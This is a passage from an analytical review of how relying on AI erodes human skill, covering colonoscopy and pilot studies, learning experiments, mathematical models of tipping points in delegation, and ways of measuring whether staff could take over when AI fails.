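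A longer recovery can result from a larger disturbance rather than lower resilience. Suppose an office loses its AI for one day, then works overtime to clear the backlog, getting through 10 per cent of a normal day's work each day. If AI handled 20 per cent of the work, the backlog takes two days to clear; if AI handled 80 per cent, it takes eight. The office works through the backlog at the same rate in both cases, but the second backlog is four times as large. Recovery times are therefore comparable only for backlogs of the same size. If the same backlog takes longer to clear than it did a year ago, the office has become less resilient, possibly because the staff who step in are out of practice.

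## Human competence to take over when AI fails

People who step in for a failed AI system rely on their *unaided competence*, the ability to do the work without it. Nobody uses this competence while the AI works, so it can decline without affecting daily results. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who described days when everything breaks and it becomes clear how little the employee still understands of the work.

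In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves operators only watching a plant, which deprives them of the practice they need to take over when something goes wrong. Takeovers happen in unusual situations, which demand more skill than the old routine did. Bainbridge also noted that the first people to supervise an automated plant had learned by running it by hand, which their successors would never do.

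The reserve of human competence can shrink because experts forget, because beginners never learn, or because an organisation loses its trainers and procedures. People can reverse some of these losses much faster than others.

### Experts who forget

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days and not on others. The study compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at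 least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 points).

These doctors had 28 years' experience on average, so a loss of skill within three months would be surprising. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* lists time trends, season and a different mix of patients as other possible explanations. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics filled the free places from their waiting lists, which raised the number of examinations in the study from 795 to 1,382. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had been examined.

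Two results add to the doubt. With the software switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. Either their loss of skill outweighed the software's help, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Detection without the software also fell unevenly. The rate for the five women doctors dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the rate for the fourteen men dropped from 25.2 to 22.4, so the women account for about two thirds of the missing detections. Unusually high rates tend to fall back by chance, a possibility Budzyń and colleagues raise for the clinics that started with the highest rates.

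A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
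|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before, but the trial does not refute the Polish study. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent. AI had not helped them find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase, and the group's growing experience could have hidden a loss of skill.

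The timing also differed, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the AI is gone. They also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, a result that the commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* treats as reassuring. But ordinary learning over three years could again mask a loss of skill. Together, the colonoscopy studies make a quick, modest loss plausible but give no evidence that it lasts.

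Pilots have worked with automation for much longer. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator with various aids switched off. The pilots had kept most of their manual flying skills. When they flew an arrival without the autopilot or the display that shows them how to steer, they left their course in only one of 48 assignments, and they did not make significantly more speed or altitude errors than with the autopilot on.

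The pilots did much worse at working out where they were and what came next. When they had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight computer, only one of the 16 avoided significant errors. Six flew the wrong heading after breaking off the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude. All 16 had once trained in this method, but none practised it.

Nobody had tested these pilots before they got used to automation, so the study cannot show how much skill they had lost. Park and colleagues, who use such failure rates to calibrate their model of skill loss, assume that nearly every pilot could once do the tasks, and so count a 38 per cent failure rate as a 38 per cent decline. They have no baseline to check this against. A 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, which Casner and colleagues describe, gives firmer evidence of loss because the researchers trained people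 to proficiency and then tested them after four months without flying. The pattern was the same, with hand-eye skills largely intact and memory for procedures much worse. Most of the work that people now hand to AI relies on memory for procedures rather than hand-eye skill.

Attention may matter as much as practice. Casner and colleagues asked the pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about. Pilots whose thoughts strayed more often from the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Following the automation closely may preserve skill, but attentive people may simply navigate better.

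### Beginners who never learn

Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment in high-school mathematics. Students with unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor did better in practice but worse afterwards without it, according to *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration*. Park and colleagues report that, after four 90-minute sessions, these students scored 17 per cent lower on the exam than the control group. With a version of the tutor that gave hints instead of answers, most or all of the harm disappeared.

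Park and colleagues fit a forgetting rate to this result, but the students were practising new material and were compared with classmates who had no AI. They probably learned less rather than forgot. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how fast a skill fades. It also doesn't measure recovery, because the students with the hint-giving tutor had nothing to recover from.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar effect among adults. They asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. All then took a quiz, without AI, on debugging, reading code and the library's concepts, which a person needs to check AI-written code. The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why,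 Anthropic study finds* gives average scores of about 50 per cent with AI and 65 without. If the scores follow bell curves, a random programmer without AI would outscore a random one with AI about 70 per cent of the time, which is the probability of superiority used for the drone experiment. The AI group took 23 minutes on the tasks and the other group took 25, a difference that could easily be chance.

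How people used the assistant seemed to matter more than whether they had it. Shen and Tamkin used screen recordings to sort the AI users into six patterns of use. In the three patterns where people asked for explanations or worked to understand the code, average scores ranged from 65 to 86 per cent. When people left the writing or debugging to the AI, averages ranged from 24 to 39 per cent. These averages are rough because the six patterns covered only about 26 people. Participants also chose how to use the AI, so keener learners may have chosen to ask questions.

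Anthropic, where the research was done, points out that the quiz covered concepts people had used only minutes before. It measured what they had just learned, but not what they would remember after a month. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, an older model, and answered in a chat window. Agents that complete whole tasks unasked leave a beginner even less to do. However, the meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no significant difference in learning between studies with older and newer versions of ChatGPT.

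AI can also improve learning. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 participants in which mathematics help written by ChatGPT produced a learning gain of 17 per cent, compared with 1.85 per cent with no help. The gains from human-written help did not differ significantly from those from ChatGPT's. If the effect of AI depends on whether the learner still does the thinking, these results are compatible with findings that AI use harms learning.

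None of these experiments shows what is happening across a profession. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a *stock–formation gap*, in which data on AI use show how people apply the skills they already have but show little about whether newcomers are acquiring them. Controlled experiments measure learning, but only in small groups. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning at scale.

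### Organisations that lose their trainers

The argument for expecting this loss is mainly arithmetical. In a hypothetical profession of 900 specialists, with thirty-year careers and five years of training, 30 people retire and 30 qualify each year. If AI takes over the routine cases on which trainees used to learn, and nobody who qualifies from that year on can work unaided, 600 competent specialists remain after ten years.

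Suppose the profession now notices and starts training 60 people a year properly, double the old number. The first of them qualify in year 15, when only 450 of the old specialists are left. From then on 60 qualify and 30 retire each year, so the profession is back at 900 in year 30, twenty years after it began to repair ten years of neglect.

Even this is optimistic about how much teaching would be available. The profession used to have six specialists for each trainee, and in year 15 it has one and a half. If it had waited thirty years, no specialists would be left to teach, and people would have to reconstruct the skill from manuals and recordings or learn it from another country. The loss of trainers is therefore the slowest to reverse. An experienced doctor who is out of practice may need only weeks or months to recover the skill, and a beginner who was never trained needs the full training,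 but a profession without trainers has to produce teachers before it can train other doctors.

For the first ten years, tests of working specialists might show no decline, because those who remain are as skilled as before.

### Measuring the reserve

Periodic tests without AI can measure this competence, but results from routine work make a weak test. If a doctor does 100 colonoscopies before AI is introduced and 100 after, the standard error on the change in detection rate is about 6 percentage points, as large as the fall in Poland. A clinic would need roughly 820 examinations in each period to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that fall. A bank of recorded cases with known findings is more efficient because every case can contain something to find or a convincing false alarm. The first test should take place before AI is introduced, or the clinic will have no baseline, as with the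 pilots. Results for new entrants should be recorded separately, and people should get too little notice to cram.

A *takeover drill* tests whether people can use their skill when something goes wrong. Casner and colleagues' simulator experiment is a good model. Without telling the pilots, they disabled the system that warns of faulty instruments, then introduced three faults. The table gives the share of the 16 pilots who took each step and the share who suffered the consequence.

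| Fault | Noticed | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lags | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator is off | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their assigned heading |
| All airspeed readings are wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning |

Almost everyone would have passed a drill that recorded only whether they noticed the fault. Even people who diagnosed it correctly often did so too late, so a drill should continue until the person has the situation under control. Drills should also vary the faults. Pilots who said they had practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better than the others, possibly because that training covers only a few familiar failures.

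An organisation using AI needs drills in which the AI stops and staff have to resume the work by hand, and others in which it keeps running but gives wrong answers that staff have to notice. A hospital can run both kinds on recorded scans without endangering patients. Drills may also make staff check the AI more carefully. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for decisions were more careful in checking automated advice.

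If a drill goes badly, the organisation can next measure how long people take to regain their former level, by giving them practice without AI and repeating the test each week. Someone who has forgotten a skill usually relearns it much faster than a beginner learns it, so the recovery time also helps to distinguish people who forgot the skill from those who never learned it. A group that scored 60 per cent and is back at 90 after two weeks has far more recoverable skill than one that is still at 60 after three months.

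Finally, an organisation or profession can count the people who qualified this year by doing the work unaided, and the people who can teach them. In the imaginary profession, the number who qualify drops from 30 to zero in the first year, while the number of competent specialists falls by only 3 per cent. The number of new entrants is therefore the earliest sign of the slowest kind of loss, and it is easy to collect. Together, the tests and counts show how large the reserve is and whether it would be enough for a failure of a given length.

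Aviation has long had rules on how recently pilots must have flown. In the United States, as Casner and colleagues describe them, pilots may go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good visibility, but only six months before flying on instruments, which relies more on the skills that fade. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration also advised airlines to encourage manual flying when conditions are suitable. Many airlines let pilots switch off the automation for practice, though the kind of practice matters. In the simulator study, 11 of the 16 pilots at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off but kept the display that shows them how to steer. Casner and colleagues think this probably does too little for the skill of reading the instruments. A programmer who types out an AI's suggestions by hand gets practice of similar value.

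### Skills that people can safely drop

Practice takes time, and not every old skill is worth it. Few adults can still extract a square root on paper, and this has done no serious harm. Park and colleagues place calculators in the safe region of their model, citing the small fall in average mathematics scores in the OECD's international school tests, from 500 in 2003 to 472 in 2022. These scores are poor evidence about calculators, because calculators were widespread long before 2003 and the 2022 score followed the pandemic's school closures. Still, the conclusion is surely right for most hand calculation.

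People can safely rely on calculators instead of doing arithmetic by hand because a faulty calculator does little harm. They can usually see that an answer is absurd, and another calculator is easy to find. This suggests that people can safely drop a skill if, without it, they would still notice when the tool fails and could restore the work by other means before the harm became serious.

| Skill | Would people notice a failure without it? | Could they restore the work in time? | Safe to drop? |
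|---|---|---|---|
| Long division by hand | Usually, from a rough estimate | Yes, with another calculator | Yes, if people can still estimate |
| Remembering a programming language's exact syntax | Yes, the program will not run | Yes, from a manual | Yes |
| Debugging | Often not | Not if other models make the same mistake | No |
| Reading scans | No, a missed tumour looks like a healthy scan | Only if trained readers remain elsewhere | Perhaps for one hospital, but not for the profession |

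Often only some of the skills in a job meet the criterion. Shen and Tamkin's quiz tested the skills that oversight requires and left out code writing, partly because anyone can correct a syntax error with a quick search. Similarly, airlines might do without the pilots' radio beacons, but the habit of tracking the aircraft's position and the next step also lets a pilot notice that the flight computer is wrong.

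Children may learn to estimate partly by doing sums on paper. If so, dropping long division (the first row of the table) would slowly remove the ability that made it safe to drop. People who abandon a skill are also badly placed to judge whether it is safe to drop, because they still benefit from what it taught them. An organisation should therefore plant wrong results in the tool's output and see whether staff who never had the skill catch them.

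## Models in which reliance on AI becomes hard to reverse

People who hand work to AI get less practice, and as their skill declines, they have more reason to hand over work. If this loop is strong enough, a gradual loss of skill can reach a tipping point. Six papers from 2026 model this loop, or a close variant of it, using equations with a named control parameter and state variable.

Nobody yet has long-term records of how AI use changes people's skills, so these models cannot predict when a point of no return would occur. They can help identify which assumptions make reliance hard to reverse, and several of those assumptions can be tested by measurement.

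### Skill and delegation

The model by Park and colleagues has two state variables, people's skill H and the share D of their tasks that they delegate to AI. The control parameter K is the AI's capability relative to an expert's. All three run from 0 to 1.

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = D(1 − D) · [γ(K − H) + δD]

The first term of the upper equation is learning, which depends on practice and so shrinks as delegation grows. Learning also depends on existing skill, apart from a small constant ε (0.01) for what people with no skill can learn from schools and manuals. The second term is forgetting. In the lower equation, delegation grows when the AI is better than people, with sensitivity γ, and also through social pressure of strength δ.

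As long as K is below 1, there are two stable states. In one, people have full skill and delegate nothing, and in the other they have no skill and delegate everything. To find the recovery rate of the first, suppose that a busy month leads skilled people to delegate a small share d of their work. With H at 1 and d small, the lower equation becomes

dd/dt = −γ(1 − K) · d

The recovery time is therefore 1/(γ(1 − K)), which is 2/γ at K = 0.5 and 20/γ at K = 0.95. At the tipping point, K = 1, the edge of the basin reaches the skilled state, which becomes unstable. Three quarters of the way from K = 0.5 to the tipping point, the recovery time has quadrupled, so slowing recovery gives an earlier warning here than it does before a fold.

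However, only delegation recovers more slowly. If something lowers skill alone, such as a long holiday, skill returns at the rate α(1 + ε) whatever the AI's capability, so timing its return after a break would give no warning.

Park and colleagues also simulated 100 people with random disturbances, and average skill collapsed at values of K well below 1. It stayed above 0.80 while K was below 0.80, but ended at 0.59 for K = 0.85, 0.16 for K = 0.90 and 0.05 for K = 0.95. Their threshold of about 0.85 comes from these results. They attribute the early collapse to disturbances pushing people over the edge of the basin.

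The starting point may also explain it. With the simulations' rates for learning, forgetting and adoption (α = 0.05, β = 0.03, γ = δ = 0.5), the edge of the basin at K = 0.85 passes through a skill of 0.94 and a delegation of 0.09. The simulated people start at about 0.8 and 0.1, already on the wrong side of that edge, so they would lose their skill even without disturbances. At K = 0.7, the same start leads back to full skill. The comparison is rough because the simulations also limit AI to 70 per cent of tasks, which the two equations leave out. But it suggests that 0.85 is roughly the capability at which people who have already lost a fifth of their skill fail to regain it, rather than the capability at which the skilled state becomes unstable.

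### Whether the loss is permanent

Park and colleagues call the dependent state irreversible. Their own equation can test this. If people stop using AI altogether, D is zero and skill follows a logistic curve:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)

The time for skill to rise from zero to one half is ln[(0.5 + ε)/(0.5ε)] / (α(1 + ε)), or about 4.6/α, which is 92 time units at α = 0.05. Park and colleagues give about 2,000 in one place and 77.8 in another. The larger figure equals 1/(αε), which is based on learning continuing at its slow initial rate, but in this equation learning speeds up as skill returns.

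They also write that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. If one time unit is a year, however, ten years of complete delegation reduce skill from 1 to 0.74, and about 37 years without AI bring it back to 0.95. Recovery is slow, perhaps too slow for a society that has lost its AI systems, but the loss of skill is not permanent.

Permanence therefore requires either very slow relearning or continued delegation. In the model, people without skill keep delegating for as long as an AI system is available. They do so even at K = 0, when the AI can do nothing, because social pressure alone sustains the habit. No real population would behave like that, so the claim that the dependent state is stable under all conditions depends on an unrealistic social-pressure term.

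The results on practice are more credible. With K at 0.9 and an AI that never failed, average skill ended at 0.127. When the AI was unavailable a quarter of the time, skill ended at 0.346, because each failure made people practise. Compulsory practice had a similar effect. Requiring people to do 20 per cent of tasks without AI raised final skill from 0.159 to 0.305, a 92 per cent increase, but still less than a third of full skill. Only the strictest requirement tested, 40 per cent, kept skill above one half. The direction of these effects is plausible, and it implies that a more reliable AI system can leave people less prepared for its failure.

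As evidence for the skill equation, Park and colleagues fitted it to 102 mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. With three parameters, it explains 94.6 per cent of the variation. Two rival models with 16 and 30 parameters fit slightly more closely, but the skill equation does better on a statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters. However, the equation also needs a starting value for each country, and the count of three leaves these out. If the starting values came from the data, the comparison unfairly favours the equation.

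More importantly, the fit does not involve the threshold, because it replaces delegation with each country's rate of internet access and omits the second equation and K. A good fit would therefore be equally compatible with a smooth decline in skill. On the seven average scores for the OECD countries, the equation beats an ordinary curve of gradual decay by 1.7 points on a similar criterion, which is too little to choose between them. Park and colleagues accept that "current evidence supports the model's parameters (decay rates) but not its structural predictions".

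### Adoption and return

Park and colleagues' simulated people kept more skill on average than the equations predict, because those who delegated little stayed skilled. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, follows such differences between people. Everyone works either with AI or without it. Work without AI is worth the person's own skill s, between 0 and 1, while work with AI is worth the same amount b to everyone. Skill changes with use:

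- without AI, ds/dt = λ_H(1 − s)
- with AI, ds/dt = −λ_A · s

Now and then each person looks at a randomly chosen colleague. If the two work differently, the person copies the colleague with a probability of one half plus 0.4 times the difference between the colleague's results and their own. To give a feel for the timescale, Lambiotte supposes that people reconsider about once a week and that skill adapts over about five weeks, so both λs are 0.2 a week. The share x of people who use AI then follows

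dx/dt = 0.8 · x(1 − x)(b − m)

where m is the average skill of those who still work without AI.

In a population of experts, m is 1, so AI spreads only if b exceeds 1, meaning AI does better work than an expert. When b is below 1, a small group of AI users shrinks at the rate 0.8(1 − b). The recovery time rises from 2.5 weeks at b = 0.5 to 25 weeks at b = 0.95, the same tenfold increase as in Park and colleagues' model.

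Returning to unaided work is harder than giving it up. Suppose everyone uses AI and has lost the skill, and one person tries to work without AI. This holdout starts with no skill and improves each week, but looks unsuccessful at first and may give up. If people copied at random, the holdout would last two weeks on average, with an average skill over that time of 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or 0.29. The exact figure is 0.32, because the least skilled holdouts give up soonest. Others follow only if this average exceeds b. In 20 simulated trials at each value of b, with 20 holdouts among 10,000 AI users, the share of trials that returned to unaided work fell to zero between b = 0.30 and b = 0.34.

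Lambiotte calls this lower threshold θ*. It depends on ρ, which compares how fast skill adapts with how fast people switch. With ρ = 0.4, θ* is 0.32, and both states are stable when b is between 0.32 and 1. At b = 0.6, for example, experts would never take up AI, but people who already rely on it would not give it up, even though they would all produce more once they had relearned the skill.

People fall into this trap when they copy what seems to work now. A manager could get staff out of it by requiring them to practise for six months, which would bring their skill back above 0.99. Lambiotte lists forward-looking decisions among the model's omissions. The model also assumes that AI is equally useful to everyone. If the user's skill also improves AI-assisted work, the range of b with two stable states narrows, in one version from 0.24 to 0.05, because people who lose their skill also get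 less from the AI.

Doubling the speed of relearning raises θ* from 0.32 to 0.49, so people return to unaided work even when AI is fairly good. The speed of forgetting does not affect θ*, because someone who returns to unaided work starts with no skill, however quickly they lost it. But faster forgetting makes it easier for a population to tip into relying on AI. At b = 0.6, with skills already adjusted to people's habits, AI takes over once more than 71 per cent of people use it if forgetting is slow (λ_A = 0.1), but once more than 48 per cent do if forgetting is fast (λ_A = 0.4).

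### Equal averages, opposite outcomes

AI adoption depends on the skill of the people who do not use AI, so the average skill of the whole population can be misleading. For example, two populations could differ in the skill of their non-users even if, in both, 70% of people use AI, 60% are fully skilled, and the other 40% have no skill.

| | Skilled people among the 30 non-users | Skilled people among the 70 AI users | Outcome at b = 0.6 |
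|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 30 | 30 | Everyone returns to working without AI |
| Population 2 | 9 | 51 | Everyone ends up using AI |

The outcomes follow from the boundary Lambiotte found in simulations of 5,000 people, where a non-user's skill counted about three times as much as the same skill in an AI user. In Population 1, anyone who looks at a non-user sees good work. In Population 2, most of the skill belongs to AI users, who are losing it, and their colleagues cannot see that skill.

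For populations that started at 70 per cent adoption, guessing the outcome from the best cut-off in average skill was right in 85.6 per cent of runs, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. Knowing the average skill of each group separately raised accuracy only to 87.8 per cent, but adding the spread of skill within each group raised it to 96.7 per cent. The spread matters because the least skilled non-users switch to AI first, which raises the average skill of the remaining non-users.

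A hospital therefore needs separate scores for doctors who use AI and doctors who do not, with the spread in each group, because a single average for all its doctors would omit the most important information.

### When the benefit of AI changes quickly

So far b has been constant. To let it vary, Lambiotte adds a 2 per cent chance that a person who reconsiders picks a way of working at random. The range of b with two stable states then shrinks to between 0.48 and 0.82, and both ends are folds. Lambiotte raises b from 0.1 to 1.2, holds it there, and lowers it again at various speeds.

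| Time for b to rise from 0.1 to 1.2, if people reconsider weekly | Adoption passes one half at | Adoption falls below one half at | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 years | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 2 years | 1.11 | 0.19 | 0.92 |

The two folds are only 0.34 apart, so delay accounts for nearly two thirds of the gap in the fast case. A slow response alone can produce much of the difference between the benefit at which adoption rises and the much lower benefit at which it falls, and an observer might mistake that difference for hysteresis. To distinguish delay from hysteresis, the benefit must change slowly or be held at each value for a long time.

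The delay also leaves time to act. In the fast case, b passes the upper fold at 0.82, and adoption passes one half about 29 weeks later, when b has reached 1.11. During those weeks the old state no longer exists, but most people still have their skill.

A temporary advantage can have a permanent effect. Lambiotte started with low adoption at b = 0.6, raised b to 1.2 for a while, as a period of low prices might, and then restored it. After 15 weeks at the higher value, adoption fell back in all 20 runs. After 16 weeks it stayed high in 30 per cent of them, and after 17 weeks in all. If skill erodes at a quarter of the speed, the critical period lengthens to about 37 weeks, and if it erodes four times as fast, it shortens to 11. (High adoption counted as permanent if it lasted another 400 weeks.)

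The cut-off at four months is sharp because the model assumes a large population of identical people, and Lambiotte did not calibrate it to data. Real organisations would reach the cut-off at different times. But a free trial of an AI system is a temporary advantage of this kind, and an organisation could test how well its staff work without AI before the trial and again before renewing.

### Crowding and diversity

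Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, developed a very similar model independently and put more weight on *crowding*. AI-assisted work resembles other AI-assisted work, so it loses value as more people use AI. If everyone uses it, the loss is c. Crowding discourages adoption, while the erosion of skill encourages it, and the balance of the two is

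Γ = (1 − η) − c

where an expert's work is worth 1 and η is the skill that remains after long reliance on AI. If people also switch spontaneously at a rate m, the benefit at which adoption x is in equilibrium is

b = 1 − Γx − m · [1/x − 1/(1 − x)]

There are two stable states when b falls with x over some range. The slope of b with respect to x is −Γ + m[1/x² + 1/(1 − x)²], and the bracketed term has a minimum of 8, at x = ½, so b falls over some range exactly when Γ > 8m. With c = 0.25, η = 0 and m = 0.002, adoption jumps up when b reaches 0.925 and falls back only when b drops to 0.325.

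Under this condition, more varied AI output would reduce crowding, but it would also raise Γ and make widespread adoption harder to reverse.

These figures assume that non-users are no more skilled than the average person, which is roughly true if people switch often. If they rarely switch, non-users stay skilled and the loop weakens. In Lambiotte's version of the formula, the term 1 − η becomes 1/(1 + ρ) when η is zero. With c = 0.25, the second stable state disappears once ρ reaches 3, when skill adapts three times as fast as people change their habits. The population may then divide into experts and people who cannot work without AI. Frigerio and colleagues point out that such a population can have the same averages as one in which everyone is mediocre.

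The two papers share their main assumptions, so although their agreement shows that the mathematics is sound, it is not independent evidence that people behave this way.

### When regaining skill takes skill

In all the models so far, people who give up AI for long enough regain their skill. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, describes a loss that persists even after AI is gone. The state variable z is *adaptive capacity*, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and the control parameter is the intensity a of AI use. Capacity grows through exploration s, such as diagnosing faults and testing alternatives, which AI displaces. With Battu's illustrative values,

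s = 0.85 − 0.6a

dz/dt = 4s · z²(1 − z) − (1 − s) · z

The crucial assumption is the square in the learning term, which means that an organisation with little capacity left learns disproportionately slowly because it also lacks the mentors and routines that turn experience into skill. The equation has a fold at a = 0.583, and its recovery rate follows from the slope at the upper stable state.

| AI intensity a | Healthy level of z | Edge of the basin | Recovery time |
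|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 1.5 |
| 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 10 |

One unit of time is how long capacity takes to fall to 37 per cent of its starting level if nobody explores. As with the simple fold, most of the warning comes late. The recovery time rises about fourfold between a = 0 and a = 0.5, then nearly sevenfold between a = 0.5 and a = 0.58.

If an organisation stops using AI altogether, the edge of the basin returns to 0.05. Capacity that has already fallen below 0.05 continues towards zero unless retraining or outside help restores it. At full AI intensity, capacity takes about five units of time to fall from 0.95 to 0.05, and an organisation that withdrew the AI before then would recover unaided. In this example, hysteresis therefore takes hold only after people have lost about 95 per cent of their capacity.

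It also depends entirely on learning being proportional to the square of z. If learning were proportional to z itself, capacity would grow back from any remnant once the AI was gone. Nobody has measured which form is right. The profession without trainers in the previous section resembles the squared case, but a doctor who is merely out of practice probably does not.

An organisation could become far less able to change its methods while still handling familiar cases well, so the loss may not show in ordinary work. Battu models a change of routine as the crossing of a barrier, at a rate roughly proportional to e^(−C/z), where C is larger for higher barriers. Halving z squares this factor, for example reducing it from one tenth to one hundredth.

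The direction of the effect depends on how people use AI. If AI suggests hypotheses that people then test, it can increase exploration, in which case more AI use strengthens capacity.

Battu proposes an experiment that could test all of these models. Researchers would bring teams to the same level of AI use, some by gradually increasing it and others by reducing it after a long period of heavy use. They would then give every team unfamiliar problems to solve without AI. The teams should do equally well if only present use matters. If past use also matters, the teams that used AI heavily should do worse, and a randomly assigned course of retraining should close the gap. A gap could still reflect slow recovery, so the researchers would have to repeat the test until the gap either closes on its own or stops shrinking.

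### Slowing over a lifetime

Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) calculate critical slowing down directly in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*. Their state variables are *fluid intelligence*, the ability to reason about new problems, and *crystallised intelligence*, accumulated knowledge. Each supports the other, and AI can strengthen or weaken that support. The control parameter K₀ is the part of AI capability that does not depend on human ability.

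In one scenario, AI weakens the contribution that reasoning makes to knowledge, and the healthy state disappears in a fold at K₀ = 11.98. The recovery rate falls as the 0.46 power of the distance to the fold, close to the 0.5 power that the simple fold equation gives. The fold appears only if AI's effect, at its limit, removes more than 1.23 times the original contribution of reasoning, which would make that contribution harmful. In other scenarios, AI raises both kinds of intelligence.

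Even if the fold exists, the slowing would be of little practical use. Without AI, the model's coefficients give a recovery time of about 20 years. For a usable warning, the recovery time should be no more than roughly a tenth of the time K₀ takes to change substantially, so that change would have to take about two centuries. Jolakoski and colleagues say that the model would need to include random fluctuations and differences between people before the slowing could serve as a target for monitoring.

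### Loss of shared knowledge

People can also lose shared knowledge. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), the state variable is a community's stock of general knowledge and the control parameter is the accuracy of AI advice. The Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), a summary from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses investing as an example. An investor needs to know about shares and bonds in general, as well as their own risk tolerance and when they will need the money.

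People who study a question for themselves usually learn about both their own situation and the subject in general, and what they learn adds a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares. If AI gives good personal advice, people study less and this shared knowledge shrinks. Acemoglu and colleagues find in their model that once the AI's accuracy passes a threshold, general knowledge can eventually vanish if people cut their effort sharply enough in response. More accurate AI can therefore make people worse off. Better ways of collecting and sharing what people learn make this loss less likely.

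The remedy in the Stone Center summary is a temporary moratorium on AI agents, to rebuild general knowledge above the tipping point, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. This implies hysteresis, because a cap alone would not bring a community already below that point back above it.

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that the model's conclusions depend on how strongly people reduce their effort, which nobody has measured, and that the model assumes AI cannot produce general knowledge itself. That assumption looks increasingly doubtful for mathematics and programming. The paper also cites a 25 per cent fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. This is weak evidence of collapse, because the stock of knowledge can keep growing while new contributions fall.

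Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, points out that the model has no overlapping generations and argues that including them would change its stability results. Older people who still know the subject would delay a collapse, but they would prevent it only if someone learns from them before they retire.

### What to measure

Each model singles out a different quantity for someone who wants to monitor reliance on AI.

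| Model | Control parameter to track | What to measure in people |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | AI capability relative to experts | How long delegation stays high after a busy period |
| Lambiotte | Value of AI-assisted work relative to an expert's | Skill of users and non-users separately, and the speed of relearning |
| Frigerio and colleagues | The same, and the similarity of AI output | Spread of skill, and how often people switch |
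| Battu | Share of exploration that AI replaces | Unaided performance on unfamiliar problems, and past AI use |
| Jolakoski and colleagues | AI capability that does not depend on people | Reasoning and knowledge over decades |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Accuracy of AI advice | Effort that people put into learning, and what they share |

The speed of relearning should be measured first. It determines how long recovery takes in Park and colleagues' model, whether recovery spreads in Lambiotte's, and whether recovery happens in Battu's. An organisation can also measure it within months, using weekly tests like those that follow a failed takeover drill. The tests should compare people who have relied on AI for different lengths of time.

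The shape of the recovery curve matters as much as its speed. If the people who have lost the most skill improve at least as fast as the others, Lambiotte's learning equation is adequate, and withdrawing AI for long enough would restore the skill. If they improve slowly at first and then speed up, the logistic curve fits better, and withdrawal works but takes longer. If they do not improve until someone teaches them, the organisation may already be below a threshold like Battu's, and it needs trainers before it can safely switch off any AI system.

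## Recovery time after outages, withdrawals and rollbacks

AI services sometimes break down, and suppliers and governments sometimes withdraw them. These events disturb all the users of a service at a known moment, so they offer the most direct test of resilience. Autocorrelation and variance give only an indirect estimate of the recovery rate, based on ordinary fluctuations, but after an outage researchers can time the recovery itself.

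Recovery time can mean how long users take to regain their output without a model that has become unavailable, or how long a developer takes to regain control over a model that misbehaves. The two need separate records because a company could be quick at stopping its models while its customers were helpless without them.

### How to time a recovery

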